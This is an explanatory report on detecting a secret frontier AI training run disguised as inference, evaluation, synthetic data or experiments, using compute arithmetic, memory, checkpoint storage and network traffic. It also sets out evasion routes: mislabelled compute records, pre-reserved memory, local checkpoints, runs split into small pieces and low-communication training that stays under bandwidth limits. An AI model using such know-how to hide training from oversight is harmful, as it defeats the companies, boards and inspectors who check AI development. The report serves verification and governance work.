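# Telling a Hidden Frontier Training Run from Inference, Evaluation and Synthetic Data Work

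## What a hidden training run would have to hide

In a hidden training run, a few people at an AI company train a powerful model without the knowledge of their colleagues, the board or the outside evaluators who test the company's models. Such a run occupies many thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI computing, for weeks or months. Omitting that many chips from the company's records would leave a gap, so the people behind the run record them under another use, such as answering customers' requests or testing existing models. Comparing the records with what the chips did could expose the false entry, depending on how training differs from the work named in the entry and how large the run is.

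People who write about this danger offer scenarios and forecasts rather than known cases. The essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* concerns AGI, meaning an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. It predicts that the first project to build one will keep it secret for some months, with only a few siloed teams, the leadership and security staff aware of what it can do. A few dozen people would then judge whether the system was safe, and if it was, a similarly small group would hold unprecedented power. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a chief executive who secretly makes the company's models loyal to himself. Assuming AI itself does not take over, the group's members guess that the chance of a CEO using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%. The fictional CEO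 alters models that the company was building anyway, which takes far less computing than training a new frontier model. But the weak internal monitoring that makes his plot possible is also relevant to hidden training runs, and the group wants tamper-proof oversight of every employee. It would not be strange for colleagues to be unaware of a model, since access to internal models already varies from the whole company to select teams or executives, according to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Training AGI in Secret* acknowledges in a footnote that its forecast fails if the training itself turns out to be hard to conceal.

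### The arithmetic of a training step

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the weights over many steps, each with three parts.

In the forward pass, the machines take a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and compute the model's prediction of each next token. They measure the error by comparing these predictions with the actual next tokens. In the backward pass, they work back through the model's layers and compute how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. In the optimiser step, they move each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. They then repeat these steps with the next batch. Inference, the use of a finished model, involves only the forward pass and leaves the weights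 unchanged.

The cost of all this is easy to approximate. Let *N* be the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens that the machines process. For each token, the forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Under the convention in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, such a pair counts as two FLOP (floating-point operations). The forward pass therefore costs about 2*N* FLOP per token. The backward pass costs twice that, because every layer needs two calculations of about the same size as the forward one: the first finds the changes to the layer's own weights, and the second carries the error back to the layer before. The optimiser step needs perhaps a dozen operations per weight, but only once per batch, which is negligible beside the work on millions of tokens. The totals are:

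- training: about 6*ND* FLOP
- inference: about 2*ND* FLOP

Both formulas leave out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which take more compute as the text gets longer. For the many recent models that use only some of their weights on each token, *N* is the number of weights used per token. Some training setups repeat the forward pass to save memory, which raises the actual total towards 8*ND*.

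Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP, which is six times the product of the two numbers. The same compute would let the model process 100 trillion tokens in inference. If a developer falsely recorded the training run as inference, there should therefore be about 100 trillion tokens of text that customers received or that is stored on disk. Training takes three times as many operations as inference per token, but not per hour of machine time. Chips that generate text one token at a time usually run well below full capacity, but a chip at full capacity does as many operations per second in inference as in training, so a high operation count alone does not show that a chip is being used for training.

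### Four other uses of the same machines

Serving means running finished models for customers, through chat products and APIs. The load rises and falls with demand, and most of it corresponds to users and bills outside the data centre.

An evaluation sweep runs a model on large sets of questions and tasks to measure its abilities or look for dangerous behaviour. Sweeps don't serve customers, and they come in bursts because developers repeat them on successive versions of a model.

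In synthetic data generation, an existing model writes text, code or worked solutions that later serve as training data. The work can occupy many chips for long periods, and the output stays inside the company.

Small experiments are short training runs, on small models or limited data, that researchers use to compare training recipes before committing to a large run. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, said that a company first wants to know "you've algorithmically got the right thing".

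Serving, evaluation and data generation are all inference, while experiments are training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing in 2025 at roughly half research and development and half inference. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that, within research and development, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. Such a company therefore routinely does a large amount of legitimate training that never leads directly to a product.

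### How large the run would be

Suppose that each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations per second. That is about 40% of the peak rate, in 16-bit arithmetic, of Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a yardstick. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is about 29 days. Other sizes scale in proportion:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Days on 100,000 chips |
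|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 7 million | 3 |
| 10^26 | 69 million | 29 |
| 5×10^26 | 347 million | 145 |
| 10^27 | 694 million | 289 |

These figures could be off by a factor of two or so. Newer chips are faster, and training in 8-bit arithmetic can nearly halve the time. A developer could also use fewer chips for longer, but only up to a point. On 10,000 chips the 10^26 run would last more than nine months, and Epoch AI judges runs longer than about nine months to be a poor use of resources, because a developer who started later would have better algorithms, better hardware and more money. A developer hiding a run might accept that loss, even though the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

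A training run of 10^26 FLOP would be about a fifth the size of the largest known run, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That run produced Grok 4, released in July 2025 by the company now named SpaceXAI. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4's release, the largest runs of late 2026 would use several times 10^27 FLOP. This extrapolation rests on thin data. Epoch AI counts publicly announced models, and where a developer discloses too little, it bases its estimates on the model's test scores. Its figures therefore omit any run that nobody announced.

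A hidden run would not have to match the largest public one. Transformer points out that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, possibly because it lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had. For a serious secret project in late 2026, 10^26 FLOP seems a reasonable low estimate of the compute needed, with the high estimate ten or more times greater.

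Company fleets are large compared with the low figure. Analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines by each chip's peak 8-bit performance relative to an H100. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3, so 100,000 H100-equivalents could be about 43,000 physical chips. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimates were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The 100,000-chip run would have taken about 6% of the largest of these fleets and 16% of the smallest. Outsiders could not find it by counting chips, because the 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, a range more than nine times the size of the run.

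As recently as September 2024, the 29-day run would have filled the largest AI data centre in the world, Colossus 1 in Tennessee, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's records. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August of that year. By December 2025, the largest site could complete more than 20 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Fleets have kept growing. SpaceXAI was heading for 1.44 million chips in September 2026, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026), although it rents some of its capacity to other companies. Spending has grown too. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, the run's 69 million chip-hours would cost about $140 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest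 work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A training run of fixed size gets easier to hide every year as a company's fleet grows, but a frontier run does not clearly get easier to hide, because frontier runs are growing too. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the compute used in frontier training runs grew about fivefold a year, which is, if anything, a little faster. Anyone who wanted a secret model to rival the best public ones would still have to divert a substantial part of the company's machines.

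### Detecting training and detecting undeclared training

Much of the thinking about how to detect training comes from work on treaties. If states agreed to halt or limit AI development, inspectors would have to check that data centres were complying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours such an agreement, explains in its *Summary* of a longer technical study that most chips that run AI models can also train them, so inspectors would need a way to verify an operator's claim to be using its chips only for inference. The *Summary* lists three methods: auditing logs of what the chips did; re-running a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust; and sorting workloads by power draw, network traffic and other signs visible from outside. The basic question is whether a chip is doing large-scale training at all, and under a ban, a reliable finding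 that it is would already be evidence of a violation.

A company that trains models every day can't identify a hidden run just by detecting training. It has to ask whether the training belongs to a project the right people know about, and how large that project has become.

Most published research addresses the inspector's question. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude that cloud companies could establish the type of a customer's workload, such as training or inference, and the amount of computing it has used, mostly from information they already hold. They add that an AI company with its own data centres should not escape the rules by labelling its use as internal. The amount of computing is directly relevant to the company's problem, but neither property identifies the project. Heim and colleagues think a cloud provider cannot determine finer details,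 such as which data went into a run, without seeing the customer's code and data. A company can in principle look at its own code and data, which gives it an advantage over any inspector, so long as the people hiding the run do not control who looks.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews classifiers, which are programs that sort workloads by measurable signs. They do well at separating AI training from other computing when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. That task is also easier than finding a hidden training run inside an AI company. The other computing on a shared machine can include climate models or molecular simulations, whereas nearly everything on an AI company's accelerators is AI work, and a good part of it is training.

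Even a perfect test, one that flagged every chip engaged in training and no others, would reveal a hidden run only if the operators had recorded its chips as doing something other than training. If they recorded the run's 100,000 chips as customer inference, the test result would contradict the record, and someone would have to explain the mismatch. But there would be no mismatch if they recorded the chips as running research experiments, because those also involve training. The run's size could still expose it, since 69 million chip-hours is a lot of experimenting, unless the operators had divided the run into pieces that each looked ordinary.

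That kind of comparison requires a record of what the company planned to train. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists items that a developer could disclose, publicly or to trusted partners, before a frontier run. They include the expected start and end dates, the expected computing in FLOP, a description of the training data and the capabilities the developer expects. An internal register could hold the same entries. The dates and the FLOP figure are the useful entries here because a checker can convert them directly into chip-hours and compare those with the machines' own records. "Undeclared training" then means training that exceeds the declared total or has no declaration.

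The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and attaches extra duties to it. That threshold is a tenth of the compute in the run worked out above. Yet when Ansari compared the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026, all three relied on companies' own figures, and none had an independent technical means of checking that developers had disclosed the runs they should have.

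## What accelerators hold in memory

Training takes far more memory per weight than inference, because the optimiser step needs values that inference does not. The backward pass produces one number for each weight, called its gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each adjustment. Most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, which are fast but so imprecise that rounding would usually erase a change of one part in a thousand to a weight. The optimiser therefore also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes can add up. Engineers call this arrangement mixed precision.

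Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up the bytes for each weight:

- the 16-bit weight: 2
- its gradient: 2
- the 32-bit copy: 4
- the two running averages: 8

Training takes a total of 16 bytes of memory per weight. A model with 1.5 billion weights thus needs at least 24 GB for training, although its 16-bit weights fill only 3 GB.

The chips must also hold activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, until the backward pass has used them. Activations take up more memory as the amount of text on each chip grows. For the same small model, Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at about 60 GB for a batch of 32 texts of a thousand tokens. Recomputing most of them when the backward pass needs them cuts that to about 8 GB but takes a third more computation. Activations still strain memory on the newest chips. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini,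 2026) describes training an open model with nearly three trillion weights, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One operation in the model's layers left more than 100 GB of saved results on each chip until Feng and Bertoncini rewrote it, which freed about 90 GB.

Inference needs the model's weights in memory. Each takes 2 bytes, or 1 if the developer has compressed the weights to 8 bits. A chip can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them, except for the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. The chip maker AMD calculates that Kimi K3, with most of its weights in 4-bit form, takes about 1,560 GB, or about 205 GB on each of eight chips. A single text of a million tokens adds about 14.5 GB of KV cache per chip.

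### A trillion weights on 141 GB chips

Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory. Training a trillion-parameter model with standard Adam takes 16 TB, which fills 114 of these chips before counting activations. For inference with 8-bit weights, the same model takes 1 TB, which fits on eight chips and leaves about 128 GB across them for the KV cache.

The 16-byte figure dates from 2019 and is still the usual baseline. *FORGE* (2026), for example, compares its own 6-byte method with it. Some training setups use more memory than this, and others use less. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024) reports that Llama 3's developers added up gradients in 32 bits, which brings the total to 18 bytes. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot trained an earlier model of 1.04 trillion weights with Muon, an optimiser that keeps one running average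 instead of two. With everything else unchanged, that brings the total to about 12 bytes. In *FlashOptim* (2026), Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues compressed Adam's averages to 8 bits and shortened the high-precision weights, which reduced the total to 7 bytes, or 5 if the software discards each gradient as soon as it has used it.

| What the chips hold | Bytes per weight | Total for a trillion weights | 141 GB chips |
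|---|---|---|---|
| Training, Adam with 32-bit gradients | 18 | 18 TB | 128 |
| Training, standard Adam | 16 | 16 TB | 114 |
| Training, Muon | 12 | 12 TB | 86 |
| Training, compressed Adam | 7 | 7 TB | 50 |
| Training, compressed Adam, gradients discarded at once | 5 | 5 TB | 36 |
| Inference, 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB | 15 |
| Inference, 8-bit weights | 1 | 1 TB | 8 |
| Inference, 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 4 |

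The gap between training and 8-bit inference could thus shrink from sixteenfold to fivefold. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality, but they ran their tests far below frontier scale, including fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights. Full training of Kimi K3 in August 2026 still involved about 10 bytes per weight, judging by the size of its saved state. Such savings also don't necessarily leave chips emptier. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, points out that a developer can use the freed memory for a larger model or longer texts.

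### Why "memory in use" misleads

Even a sixteenfold difference in total memory may not show up in any one chip's reading. Serving software commonly reserves most of a chip's memory for the KV cache when it starts, so the reading stays high regardless of how many customers the chip is serving. Training software also keeps memory it has finished with so that it can reuse it.

The reading also depends on how many chips share the job. Rajbhandari and colleagues showed how to divide the training state among chips without redundant copies. The 16 TB of training state comes to about 16 GB per chip when divided among 1,024 chips. The eight chips serving the 8-bit model each hold 125 GB of weights, nearly eight times as much. Activations usually take up much of the remaining space on a training chip, so both kinds of chip may look almost full.

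Some of the training state may not be on the accelerators. Feng and Bertoncini kept the 16-bit weights on the chips and moved much of the optimiser state to host memory, the server's ordinary memory. The weights on such a chip take 2 bytes each, the same as in 16-bit inference. A checker who also looked at host memory would find a lot of training state there. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of training a smaller model, a single server held about 1.4 TiB of it in host memory. Serving systems can also move KV cache to the host, though, so full host memory isn't proof of training. Host memory use is also easy to overstate. *FlashNext-RL* reports that adding up the memory of each process overstated the trainer's true use by 43%, because eight processes shared one large table that was counted in full for each.

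Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) removes most of the training state. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set, so only the added weights need gradients and running averages. If a trillion-parameter model had a billion added weights, their training state would take 16 GB instead of 16 TB. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops serving software, used LoRA to train Kimi K3 on its 4-bit weights, with the same chips for rollouts and training. In 12 hours, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. Memory totals are therefore a poor way to detect a hidden project that improves an existing model. LoRA can't so easily replace the long initial training of a new model, because it starts from weights that are already trained.

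### What changes over time

The order in which memory fills is more informative than the total used. A serving job loads its weights, reserves space for the cache and then stays roughly level. In a simple training job, memory rises as the weights load, again when the first backward pass produces gradients, and again when the first optimiser step creates the running averages. After that, activations accumulate and are freed in every step. An operator can obscure the early pattern by reserving memory in advance. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) encountered this tactic and added classifier features covering the first 30 seconds and the time to reach a plateau.

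A more direct check is whether the weights change. A program on the server could compute a short fingerprint of the weights at intervals and compare it with the fingerprint of the model named in the record. In a serving job the two should match until the company installs a new version, whereas full training changes the weights at every step. An outside inspector might have trouble getting permission for this, but a company can read its own models. The program would have to include any weights added to the model, or it would miss LoRA training. A mismatch alone would not prove that a machine is training, because machines that generate rollouts for reinforcement learning only run the model but regularly receive new weights from the machines that train it.

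### Checkpoints

A large run also leaves traces in storage. The chips work in lockstep, so one failure can stop the whole run. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) reports that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B used 16,000 chips for 54 days and had a failure every 2.8 hours. Developers therefore save checkpoints to storage, which contain everything needed to restart the run, including the optimiser state.

That makes a checkpoint much larger than a finished model. A finished trillion-parameter model would take 2 TB in 16-bit form. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs computing benchmarks, puts a checkpoint for a model of that size at 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimiser state. Slides published by OpenSFS (2026) give 18 TB for the same benchmark. Compression also narrows this gap. The method of Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues cuts a checkpoint from 12 bytes per weight to 5. The full checkpoint for Kimi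 K3 was about 28 TB, and Feng and Bertoncini estimate that writing it to shared storage at 5 to 6 GB per second would take 75 to 90 minutes.

It is less certain how often a checker would see such a write. MLCommons assumes about 20 checkpoints between failures, or one every 9.3 minutes on 16,000 chips and every 1.5 minutes on 100,000. Servers can save checkpoints to their own drives and copy only some to shared storage, so many never need to leave the servers. In one run with 800 billion weights, the storage company VAST Data found that a checkpoint arrived every 40 minutes and took a median of 3.6 minutes to write.

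Suppose the 29-day run on 100,000 chips trained a trillion-parameter model and wrote a 15 TB checkpoint to shared storage every 40 minutes. It would write about 1,040 checkpoints, or nearly 16,000 TB. If the company had recorded the run as synthetic data generation, the 100 trillion tokens expected from that much computing would take up only 400 TB, at four bytes each. The run would have written about forty times that amount, in large, regular bursts. Developers delete most old checkpoints, so the log of writes is better evidence than what remains on disk.

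The people behind the run could keep checkpoints off shared storage by saving them to each server's own drive, but a checkpoint stored there is lost if the whole server fails. VAST Data cites a Meta finding that only 5% of failures were of this kind. Under the MLCommons model, 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day, so two or three a day would destroy part of the saved state. Copying the state to other servers would let the run survive these failures but would add network traffic.

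A checkpoint with optimiser state is strong evidence of training, and its size roughly indicates the size of the model. A 15 TB checkpoint would contradict a record of inference or of experiments on small models. Evaluation jobs read successive checkpoints, but they need only the weights and have no reason to write optimiser state. But these figures come from engineers who wanted faster storage, and none of them tested whether checkpoint writes could reveal a hidden run.

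### When neither the server nor the chip is trustworthy

All these checks fail if whoever runs the machines can falsify the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an adversary may control both the server and the accelerator, and examines what a checker can learn just by giving the chip a task and timing its response.

In their memory test, the chip must store a block of random data. At a random moment within each two-minute window, the checker sends fresh random numbers, and the chip must combine them with the stored data in a calculation that jumps unpredictably around the block. If the operator has moved the block to host memory to make room for something else, every jump has to cross a slower connection. Over 550 measurements with a 60 GB block on an H100, the gap in response time between a block on the chip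 and one in host memory exceeded 350 milliseconds, which made the two cases trivial to tell apart. When the researchers ran a language model with 72 billion weights on the same chip, part of the block spilled into host memory and the answers slowed visibly.

The test used negligible power and barely slowed models that fitted in memory beside the block. Its main drawback is that it occupies 60 GB of the 80 GB on a standard H100, so it suits chips that are supposed to be idle better than chips serving customers. Monfared and colleagues also tried three kinds of computing puzzle, based on hashing, long sequential calculations and matrix multiplication. Other work on the chip delayed the solutions, but the puzzles have to run continuously and draw considerably more power than the memory test.

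The competing work in all these experiments was inference. The tests can reveal that something is occupying a chip, but the researchers did not show that the tests can distinguish training from inference, and they report no detection or false-alarm rates. A chip could also pass the memory test while taking part in a very large training run. If a trillion-parameter model's training state were split across 1,024 chips, each chip's 16 GB share would fit in the 20 GB left over, although with little room for activations.

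*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay about enforcing a treaty, describes a stricter variant in which inspectors fill nearly all of a server's memory with generated data, check a random sample and then reload only the declared model. To rule out a hidden 1 GB model on a server with 100 chips of 192 GB each, the data would have to cover all but 0.005% of the memory. The essay says this may be impractical because inspectors may not know every place where a server can store data. It presents "proof of memory" as more promising. Inspectors would re-run declared requests to measure how much memory they need and compare that with how much the servers have, but the essay says nobody has yet demonstrated a robust version. Wiping memory would at least disrupt training more than serving, because a serving job only has to reload its fixed weights, while a training job loses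 its optimiser state unless it has saved a copy somewhere the wipe doesn't reach.

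## How machines talk to each other in training and in inference

Traffic between servers is harder to falsify than a server's own memory readings, because the switches it passes through count it separately. A frontier training run needs far more than one server, so it can't avoid this traffic. Whether the traffic exposes a hidden run depends on how much traffic the declared work would have produced anyway.

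### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, many copies of the model each process a different part of the batch. Each copy computes its own gradients, and the copies then average them so that all make the same change to their weights. The amount of data exchanged in this step, called gradient synchronisation, depends on the number of weights and not on how much text the batch contains. The copies are usually arranged in a ring. Pieces of the gradients travel round it once, while each copy adds its share, and then again to deliver the totals. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Life of a Token* that each copy therefore sends nearly twice the size of the gradients at every training step.

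The other three methods divide a single copy of the model. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so the chips must combine partial results before continuing. In Avesani and colleagues' example, eight chips training a small model combine 50 MB of results every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds during the backward pass. Developers usually confine this method to one node, where the links are fastest.

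Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. Each group sends its activations to the next, and in training, gradients travel back in the opposite direction. Expert parallelism suits models whose layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, but use only a few for each token. The developer spreads the experts over many chips. At each of these layers, a token's data travels to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back.

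| Method | What the chips exchange | In training | In inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for every weight | Once per step | Nothing |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results within a layer | Forward and backward | Forward |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations between groups of layers | Forward and backward | Forward |
| Expert parallelism | Token data sent to experts and back | Forward and backward | Forward |

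Large training runs and large serving systems both combine several of these methods, but gradient synchronisation is the only one unique to training. Copies of a model in the same training run must regularly combine their results, which copies answering different customers don't need to do.

Message size can also differ. When a serving system generates text one token at a time, each tensor-parallel exchange carries only about 8 to 16 KB per token, according to *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026), while data-parallel training sends its gradients in bulk after the backward pass. But serving systems process a customer's whole prompt at once, so a prompt of many thousands of tokens produces much larger messages.

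### The gap between gradients and tokens

Some researchers want to use this difference to enforce a ban on large training runs. Inspectors would limit the bandwidth between groups of chips so that tokens could still get in and out but gradients could not. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the gap for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes each, its gradients take up 1.342 TB. At every step, a copy of the model sends that much data and receives the same amount. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic averages about 2.7×10^11 bytes per second, which they round to 10^11.

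For inference, they assume a unit of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens per second, which is towards the high end for this model. At two bytes per token, the unit exchanges about 1.4 MB per second with the outside, or roughly 10^6 bytes. Training would therefore need about 100,000 times as much bandwidth.

Aaron Scher, who supervised that project, had already found an even larger gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 128 chips per copy of the model for most of the run. It puts gradient traffic at 131 GB per second in each direction and inference tokens at 85 KB per second, a ratio of about 1.5 million. Pipeline parallelism narrows the gap because activations are much smaller than a full set of gradients, but the activations are still at least a thousand times larger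 than the tokens.

Both calculations count only traffic entering or leaving a group of chips large enough to hold the whole model. Training and inference differ much less in the traffic between chips inside the group.

### The prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two nodes, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a single Ethernet link of about 12.5 GB per second. A small program on each node read the traffic counters every 15 seconds, and most results are five-minute averages.

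The training runs fine-tuned two language models, including one with 8 billion weights, across all four chips. Traffic between the nodes averaged 2 to 3 GB per second. Text inference with Llama 2 70B averaged about 10 KB per second. Image generation produced peaks of about 700 KB per second at one request every two seconds. Video generation sent less, because each clip took so long to compute.

They settled on a limit of 1 MB per second. One of the training runs exchanged more than 10 TB. Exchanging that much would take about an hour and a half at 2 GB per second and nearly four months at 1 MB per second. To monitor traffic without limiting it, they found the volume over a longer period more reliable than momentary rates, and set an alert at 2 GB in an hour.

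These results agree with the calculation, but the test's design made a large gap likely. The text model ran on a single node, so the link between the nodes carried little more than requests and answers. The training software split each model's weights across both nodes and had to collect them again on every pass, which added to the gradient traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that production systems use dozens of chips across many nodes and combine several kinds of parallelism. They also call their monitor trivially easy to deceive, because it is software running on machines that the monitored company controls.

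### Training that synchronises rarely

Low-communication training reduces the traffic between groups of machines. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each group trains its own copy of the model separately for perhaps hundreds of steps. The groups then average the changes in their weights since the last exchange and continue from the result. Each exchange is about as large as an ordinary gradient synchronisation but happens far less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports exchanges up to 500 times less frequent. Volunteers trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, synchronising once every 38 minutes.

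When Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained the 8-billion-weight model with DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps, the total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Instead of a steady 2 GB per second, the traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, with silence between them. The bursts were still more than 10,000 times the rate of text inference, and they triggered the 1 MB alert. Spreading the same traffic evenly would not have avoided the alert, since 100 GB averages about 20 MB per second if the run took about as long as the ordinary one.

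Other researchers have also compressed the data in each exchange, in one case by a factor of 117 without harming fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could exchange data 100 times less often and make each exchange 100 times smaller. For Llama 3.1 405B, that cuts the required bandwidth from 131 GB per second to about 13 MB per second. They therefore suggest a limit of 125 KB per second, which they estimate is just above what inference needs. This limit would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

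Exchanging data less often may reduce a model's quality. In the studies that Scher and Thiergart review, a model with 150 million weights did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. A model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500. Kryś and colleagues say that models with around 10 billion weights, trained across continents in this way, scored below others of their size, though the projects mainly aimed to show that such training was possible. All these models are far smaller than those at the frontier, so it remains uncertain how much quality a hidden frontier run would lose.

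### What serving systems send

DeepSeek's own serving system is very different from the prototype. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), the company spreads the experts of one copy of the model over 4 nodes to process prompts and over 18 nodes, or 144 chips, to generate text. Every token therefore crosses the network many times.

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the traffic. A DeepSeek-V3-style model has 58 layers with experts and sends each token to eight of them per layer, according to *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026). Each token's data consists of 7,168 numbers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives one byte per number on the way to the experts and two on the way back, so each token produces about 10 MB of traffic. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300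 generated tokens per second on each eight-chip node, which works out to about 220 GB per second per node. This is an upper estimate, because some of the chosen experts will be on the token's own node. Even so, one node generating text could send about as much as Sarbakysh and Moskvin's formula gives for a whole copy of the model in training.

Their argument still holds if the boundary encloses the entire serving unit. But the 128-chip groups that Scher and Thiergart propose would be too small for DeepSeek's 144-chip unit, and a larger group leaves more room for training inside it, which the limit does not prevent.

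KV caches are a bigger problem because they travel between units. Processing a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while generating text takes a lot of memory bandwidth, so large operators now run the two steps on separate machines. The machines that process the prompt must send its KV cache to those that generate the answer. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) puts the cache at 0.27 GB for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.3 GB for Llama 3 70B. At 1 MB per second, sending it would delay the start of the answer by about 4.5 minutes for DeepSeek-V3 and 22 minutes for Llama 3 70B. *ARK* (2026) gives 48 GB for a prompt of 100,000 tokens on Llama 3.1 405B, which would take more than 13 hours to send.

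*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports how fast an eight-chip server produces KV cache. Across six models and four prompt lengths, the rate ranged from about 0.1 to 7.5 GB per second. The lowest rate is a hundred times the prototype's limit. With the most demanding model, a 512-chip cluster processing 32,000-token prompts would send out about 475 GB per second. Newer model designs produce much less cache because most of their layers keep only a small, fixed amount of information about earlier text. With Ring-2.5-1T, a trillion-parameter model of this kind, the same cluster would send out about 21 GB per second.

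AI agents add to network traffic because they process the same long text repeatedly, and their serving systems often fetch a stored KV cache instead of recomputing it. *DualPath* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 loads about 22 GB of cache for every 10^15 operations in such work, enough to leave chips idle while they wait for storage.

An inspector could require each operator to keep prompt processing and text generation inside one group of chips. Otherwise the limit on traffic between groups would have to rise to allow KV caches, and it would then allow low-communication training too. Scher and Thiergart's compressed version of that training needs 13 MB per second for 128 chips, while the model with the least KV cache traffic in Moonshot's benchmark sends about 100 MB per second from eight.

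Loading a model also breaks the limit. With 8-bit weights, the 671-billion-weight model would take nearly eight days to load at 1 MB per second. At Scher and Thiergart's stricter limit, Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days in 16-bit form. Scher and Thiergart propose a switch that allows full speed at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exempting rare bursts or sending weights through a trusted server that checks them first. They also point out that loading moves data in only one direction, while training moves it in both.

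### Measurements from working clusters

Several operators have published measurements of training traffic. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a conference summary of Alibaba's training network, describes a few periodic bursts of around 50 GB per second on each server. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, report on an 800-chip cluster in Japan that one project used to adapt language models for medicine. During the busiest minute of a 64-node job, each of a node's eight network ports carried about 22.6 GB per second, counting both directions, or about 180 GB per second for the node. This is close to the 220 GB per second estimated above for a node serving DeepSeek's model. Konishi and colleagues note that one-minute readings smooth out shorter bursts, so the true peaks may have been higher.

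They also timed the exchanges in a benchmark that trained a model with 175 billion weights on 256 chips. On the chip they profiled, transfers between pipeline stages took 91% of the communication time and gradient synchronisation took less than 4%. These are shares of time, not bytes, and they depend on how the developer divides the model. But for most of the communication time in that run, a checker would have seen a kind of traffic that inference also produces.

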